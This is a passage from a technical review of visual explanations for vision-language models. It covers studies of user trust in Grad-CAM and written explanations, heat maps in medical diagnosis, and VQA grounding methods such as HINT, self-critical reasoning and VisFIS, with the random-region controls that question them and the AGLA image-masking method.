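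It is still unclear whether Grad-CAM maps raise people's trust in wrong answers from multimodal language models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment with such a model. *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that few studies of trust in these models involve real users, and that researchers often use another AI model in their place. Grad-CAM still appears in user studies of other tasks. For example, *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026) used it to help people classify dog breeds.

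Researchers have tested written explanations more thoroughly, and these can raise trust without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode incorrect advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. People got more decisions right overall with explanations, but there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested text questions without images, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

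Showing people scores for the quality of an explanation can also help them judge an answer. Participants in *Believing without Seeing* (2026) judged a model's answers from its written explanations, without seeing the image. When they also saw quality scores for each explanation, their accuracy improved by 11.1% and they believed wrong answers 15.4% less often. One score measured how well the explanation matched the image, and the other measured how well it separated the answer from the alternatives. Heat maps don't come with such a score, but the result of a deletion test could serve as one.

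### Doctors and documents

Medical studies have tested visual explanations, though mostly for diagnosis rather than VQA, and their results conflict. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is good evidence that heat maps can help.

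Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that, across all the kinds of explanation, half trusted false AI diagnoses. The explanations may not have caused this trust, since some physicians might have believed the diagnoses anyway. By contrast, in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven clinicians found the maps too broad and often off target, and five of them said they fully distrusted the model. Both reactions can be mistaken, because a wrong answer may come with a neat map, and a vague map may misrepresent a good model.

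Maps seem more useful when the reader can check the highlighted evidence. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about scanned documents. The model first makes a heat map of relevant text, then draws a box where it expects the answer, and finally reads the answer from that box alone. The box therefore shows which part of the document was available to the last step, which Grad-CAM can't guarantee. The boxes covered 70% of the correct region on average when the answer was right and only 13% when it was wrong, so a misplaced box was a useful warning of a wrong answer.

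The 17 participants in the study could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and could work out the right answer from the explanations alone. They reported that the explanations did not lead them to trust the model blindly. However, the design lowers accuracy. On the larger of two document test sets, the model answered 61% of questions exactly right, compared with 80% for a similar model without the box.

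## Does correcting the map correct the answer?

Researchers can train a VQA model until its gradients are largest in the region a person would use. This keeps the model's design, whereas the document model is restricted to a box. If wrong evidence causes wrong answers, the trained model should get more questions right.

Researchers tested this idea from 2019 onwards, mostly on UpDn, a model that works from detected objects. Multimodal language models have since largely replaced such models, but the research includes a control experiment that any newer method should have to pass.

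### A test set with different answer frequencies

In most VQA datasets, the training and test questions have similar answer frequencies, so a model with a strong language prior can do well without using the image much. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced a test set called VQA-CP ("changing priors") to prevent this. The paper sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words, then grouped each type's questions by answer and assigned whole groups at random to training or test. So the most common answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. UpDn gets about 63% of questions right on VQA v2 but only about 40% on VQA-CP.

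### Ranking regions as people rank them

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, proposed the best-known training method of this kind. Three of them had also worked on Grad-CAM. HINT, or human importance-aware network tuning, starts from the human attention maps that Das and colleagues collected and gives each detected object $r$ a score:

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r) + E_{\text{out}}(r)}$$

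Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average brightness of the human map inside the object's box and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. The model's own score for the object is the sum of the gradients of the right answer's score $y$ with respect to the numbers $P^r_i$ that describe the object:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial P^r_i}$$

This is a relative of Grad-CAM, but it doesn't multiply the gradients by the features or apply a ReLU. HINT compares every pair of objects and finds the set $S$ of pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to people. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

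$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers and $\lambda$ is 10 for VQA. For the surfer, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Object | People's score | Model's score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Man | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model ranks the waves below both the man and the sky, while people rank the waves first. These two pairs add 0.4 and 0.2 to the loss. The man and the sky are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing.

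HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73% with human maps for only about 6% of the data. The rank correlation between the model's map and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, so the training made the maps somewhat more plausible.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, and accuracy stayed at 39.37%. They argue that later layers don't have to use the regions the model attends to. When they masked objects one at a time, the effect on the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights. That supports using gradients, but the correlation is far from perfect, and training a model to produce particular gradients could weaken their connection to the evidence it uses.

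### When the right region supports the wrong answer

HINT's ranking loss applies only to the right answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that the right region can also support a wrong answer. When asked what a man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training. The banana in the picture was the object that most influenced this answer, so a map for "hot dog" would have highlighted the right region.

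Their method measures how sensitive an answer $a$ is to an object $v$, written $S(a,v)$, by summing the gradients of the answer's probability with respect to the object's numbers. It starts with a set $I$ of six objects that probably includes the one a person would use. One part of the loss makes the right answer $a^*$ at least as sensitive to some object in this set as to any object outside it:

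$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i\in I}\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(0,\ S(a^*,v_j) - S(a^*,v_i)\big)$$

The object that gives the smallest sum becomes the decisive object $v^*$. The self-critical part then compares the right answer with up to five wrong answers that the model considers more likely, the set $B$:

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\big(S(a,v^*) - S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

In the banana example, this loss falls as "hot dog" becomes less sensitive to the banana, or as "banana" becomes more sensitive to it. The weight $w(a)$ is small for answers similar in meaning to the right one, so "cattle" adds little to the loss when the right answer is "cow".

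Wu and Mooney report that UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5% when they chose the objects from people's written explanations. $L_{\text{infl}}$ alone brought it to 47.8%. They also measured how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the decisive object than the right answer was. The rate fell from 35.5% of test questions to 19.6%. On VQA v2, where the prior remains useful, accuracy dropped from 63.5% to 62.2%.

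One of their results already suggested that the choice of region might not matter much. When they picked objects based only on mentions in the question or answer, the sets contained only 57.1% of the objects chosen from the written explanations, but accuracy was still 48.5%.

### Irrelevant regions worked just as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the region mattered at all. They trained UpDn with both methods, using people's regions, then repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions. They also tried random scores, either fixed or drawn again on every pass through the data. These are the accuracies on the VQA-CP test:

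| Regions used in training | HINT | Self-critical method |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, drawn again on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of region weren't statistically significant, and at 0.2 points or less, they were too small to matter much anyway. The choice of region did affect the maps. The correlation between HINT's maps and the human maps was 0.102 after training on relevant regions, about 0.05 after training on random ones and close to zero after training on irrelevant ones. Training on relevant regions therefore corrected the maps a little, but the answers improved about as much after training on random or irrelevant regions.

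Shrestha and colleagues counted a right answer as well grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant ones. Even after training on relevant regions, 70% of HINT's right answers and 80% of the self-critical method's didn't meet this standard.

They attribute the gains to regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered UpDn's accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. They think the model came to rely less on its language prior, which helps on a test where that prior is wrong.

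The gains by question type fit this explanation. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but by less than 2 points on questions with a number as the answer and by 0.3 points on all others. "No" is the more common answer in VQA-CP's training questions and "yes" in its test questions, so a model can gain a lot just by answering "no" less often. Counting, which barely improved, depends more on finding the right objects.

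To show that no regions were needed, Shrestha and colleagues replaced both methods with a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, a^*) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the model's scores $p$ are from their targets. Fine-tuning with this loss on 1% of the training questions raised accuracy to 48.9%.

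This is strong evidence that a VQA-CP gain doesn't require better grounding, but it doesn't explain how the gain arises. Suppose 80% of the training answers to one kind of question are "no", and a model sees only the question. With the usual loss, its best scores are 0.8 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes". With the extra term and $\lambda = 1$, they become 0.4 and 0.1, so the model still answers "no". The gain presumably comes from changes during a short period of fine-tuning, before the scores settle at those values.

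*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which shares authors with the paper by Shrestha and colleagues, found that yes-or-no accuracy on VQA-CP depended strongly on when training stopped and on other settings. The dataset has no official validation set (a separate set of questions for choosing such settings), and most researchers had used the test questions instead.

The paper also found that answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test are roughly the inverse of those in training. If 80% of the training answers are "no", a program could answer "yes" 80% of the time without looking at any picture. Simple tricks, including answering at random, beat the best published methods on some types of question. A higher VQA-CP score is therefore weak evidence that a model has started to use the right region.

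### Replies to the random-region result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the random-region control and designed a method to pass it. Their loss has four parts besides the usual one:

- The model should give the right answer when it receives only the important objects.
- It should consider all answers about equally likely when it receives only the unimportant ones.
- Its gradients for unimportant objects should be close to zero.
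- Its importance scores should match people's scores.

The requirements about partial inputs resemble insertion and deletion tests, so the training doesn't depend on gradients alone. Ying and colleagues report higher accuracy with both familiar and changed answer frequencies, but no such improvement when they used random regions. This is much better evidence that people's regions can help. They also found that answers were more accurate when the model's importance scores were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible and unfaithful.

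Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point to a different problem. UpDn can't use an object that its detector missed or mislabelled. If the detector calls a cow a horse, training the model to rely on that box teaches it to answer "cow" when its input describes a horse. In their experiments with GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them.

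Researchers also usually matched detected objects to people's annotations by position alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant. Requiring the object's name and attributes to match as well lowered the average to 2.6, so more than half of the objects matched by position were irrelevant.

To correct this, Reich and Schultz described each object with words for its name and attributes, which let them add missing objects and fix wrong labels in the training data. They tested the models on questions for which the detector had found everything necessary. The table gives accuracy on the questions with changed answer frequencies:

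| Extra training | Original objects, matched by position | Corrected objects, matched by position | Corrected objects, matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Attention weights | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Self-critical method | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

HINT made UpDn slightly worse with the original objects, but added 1.6 points with corrected objects and accurate matching. VisFIS added 6.3 points in that corrected setup. Training the attention weights had failed in HINT's own experiments, but now worked better than HINT.

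This comparison doesn't include random regions, but the middle column is a partial substitute because many of its "relevant" objects are wrong. VisFIS loses more than 2 points with the less accurate matching, so it seems to benefit from better regions. HINT and the self-critical method lose less than 1 point each, so the evidence that they need the right regions is still weak. On a second dataset, based on the human attention maps, corrected objects gave no consistent benefit. Reich and Schultz suggest this may be because its annotations are sparser and its questions more open.

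Correcting the objects, without any extra loss term, added 6.6 points, a larger gain than any of the training methods applied afterwards produced. Some wrong answers that looked like a failure to use the right region probably came from missing or mislabelled evidence.

### A test that requires the right object

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, also by Reich and Schultz, measured how many right answers on VQA-CP were grounded. UpDn answered about 36% of the questions correctly without grounding and 14% correctly with it. Reich and Schultz argue that in a proper test, a right answer should require both grounding and correct reasoning.

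To make such a test, the paper changed the description of the relevant object and kept the question the same. If the right answer was "cat", for example, it altered the object's features to describe a dog, which made "dog" the right answer. UpDn got only 16.3% of these altered examples right. After training on corrected objects, it got 64.4% right, and the share of questions with good grounding rose from 27% to 66%. Accuracy on the unaltered examples rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the improvement.

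This is the clearest case here of grounding and answers improving together, and it used no loss that corrects gradients. But the model received descriptions of objects in words, so the result may not carry over to models that process pixels. A multimodal language model has no separate object detector to cause errors, but it can still lose small objects when it shrinks the image.

The random-region control does apply to multimodal language models. If training one on marked regions raises its accuracy, researchers should repeat the training with random regions of the same size to test whether the choice of regions caused the gain. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on altered photographs instead of marked regions, so the model's gain on POPE doesn't settle this question.

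### Masking the image while the model answers

Some newer methods use a map to change the input image instead of retraining the model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (An, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes one called AGLA, or assembly of global and local attention. It masks regions that seem irrelevant to the question, then combines the model's outputs for the original and masked images.

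AGLA takes its map from BLIP's matching model, not from the model that answers the question. The map is the gradient-weighted attention described earlier for BLIP, added up over the words of the question. AGLA then masks a share of the image equal to half the matching score, so with a score of 0.8 it masks the 40% of the image where the map is dimmest.

LLaVA-1.5, or another multimodal language model, then processes both images. At each step of the answer, AGLA adds their logits:

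$$p = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{original}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{masked}}\big)$$

Softmax converts logits into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the masked image. AGLA also excludes any token that was very unlikely given the original image, so the masked image can't introduce an implausible answer.

On the hardest version of POPE, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.1%. An and colleagues attribute such gains to removing distractions, such as a road that leads the model to report a car. They also tried other ways of using the images on an easier set of POPE questions:

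| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 81.9% |
| Image masked by the map | 83.5% |
| Original image and a randomly masked one | 83.6% |
| Original image and one masked by the map | 86.1% |

Random masking produced 1.7 of the 4.2 points that AGLA gained. The other 2.5 points are good evidence that the map helped, but comparing AGLA only with the original image would have overstated the map's contribution.

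Random masking can help by making the model give its most probable answer more often, even if the masked image adds no new information. In these experiments, LLaVA-1.5 picked each token at random according to its probability, so it sometimes gave a less probable answer. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the masked image gives the same logits as the original. With $\alpha = 1$, adding the two sets of logits doubles every logit, which squares the probabilities before they are rescaled. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

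This effect disappears when the model always picks the most probable token. With that setting, AGLA raised accuracy on a harder set of POPE questions by only 1.4 points, from 83.6% to 85.0%. When the model sampled from its 50 most probable tokens, the gain on the same questions was 5.3 points. Much of AGLA's benefit may therefore come from making the choice of tokens less random.

The remaining gain doesn't show what LLaVA-1.5 used for its original answer. BLIP's map could be completely unfaithful to LLaVA-1.5 and still help, as long as it kept the useful parts of the image. AnswerMap's close-ups have the same limitation.

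BLIP may also contribute its own ability to recognise objects. One could check this by measuring how accurately its matching score alone answers the POPE questions, and by testing whether a map from LLaVA-1.5 works as well as BLIP's. Finding out whether an empty road made LLaVA-1.5 report a car would still require editing the road out of the image, as with the flower's pistil.
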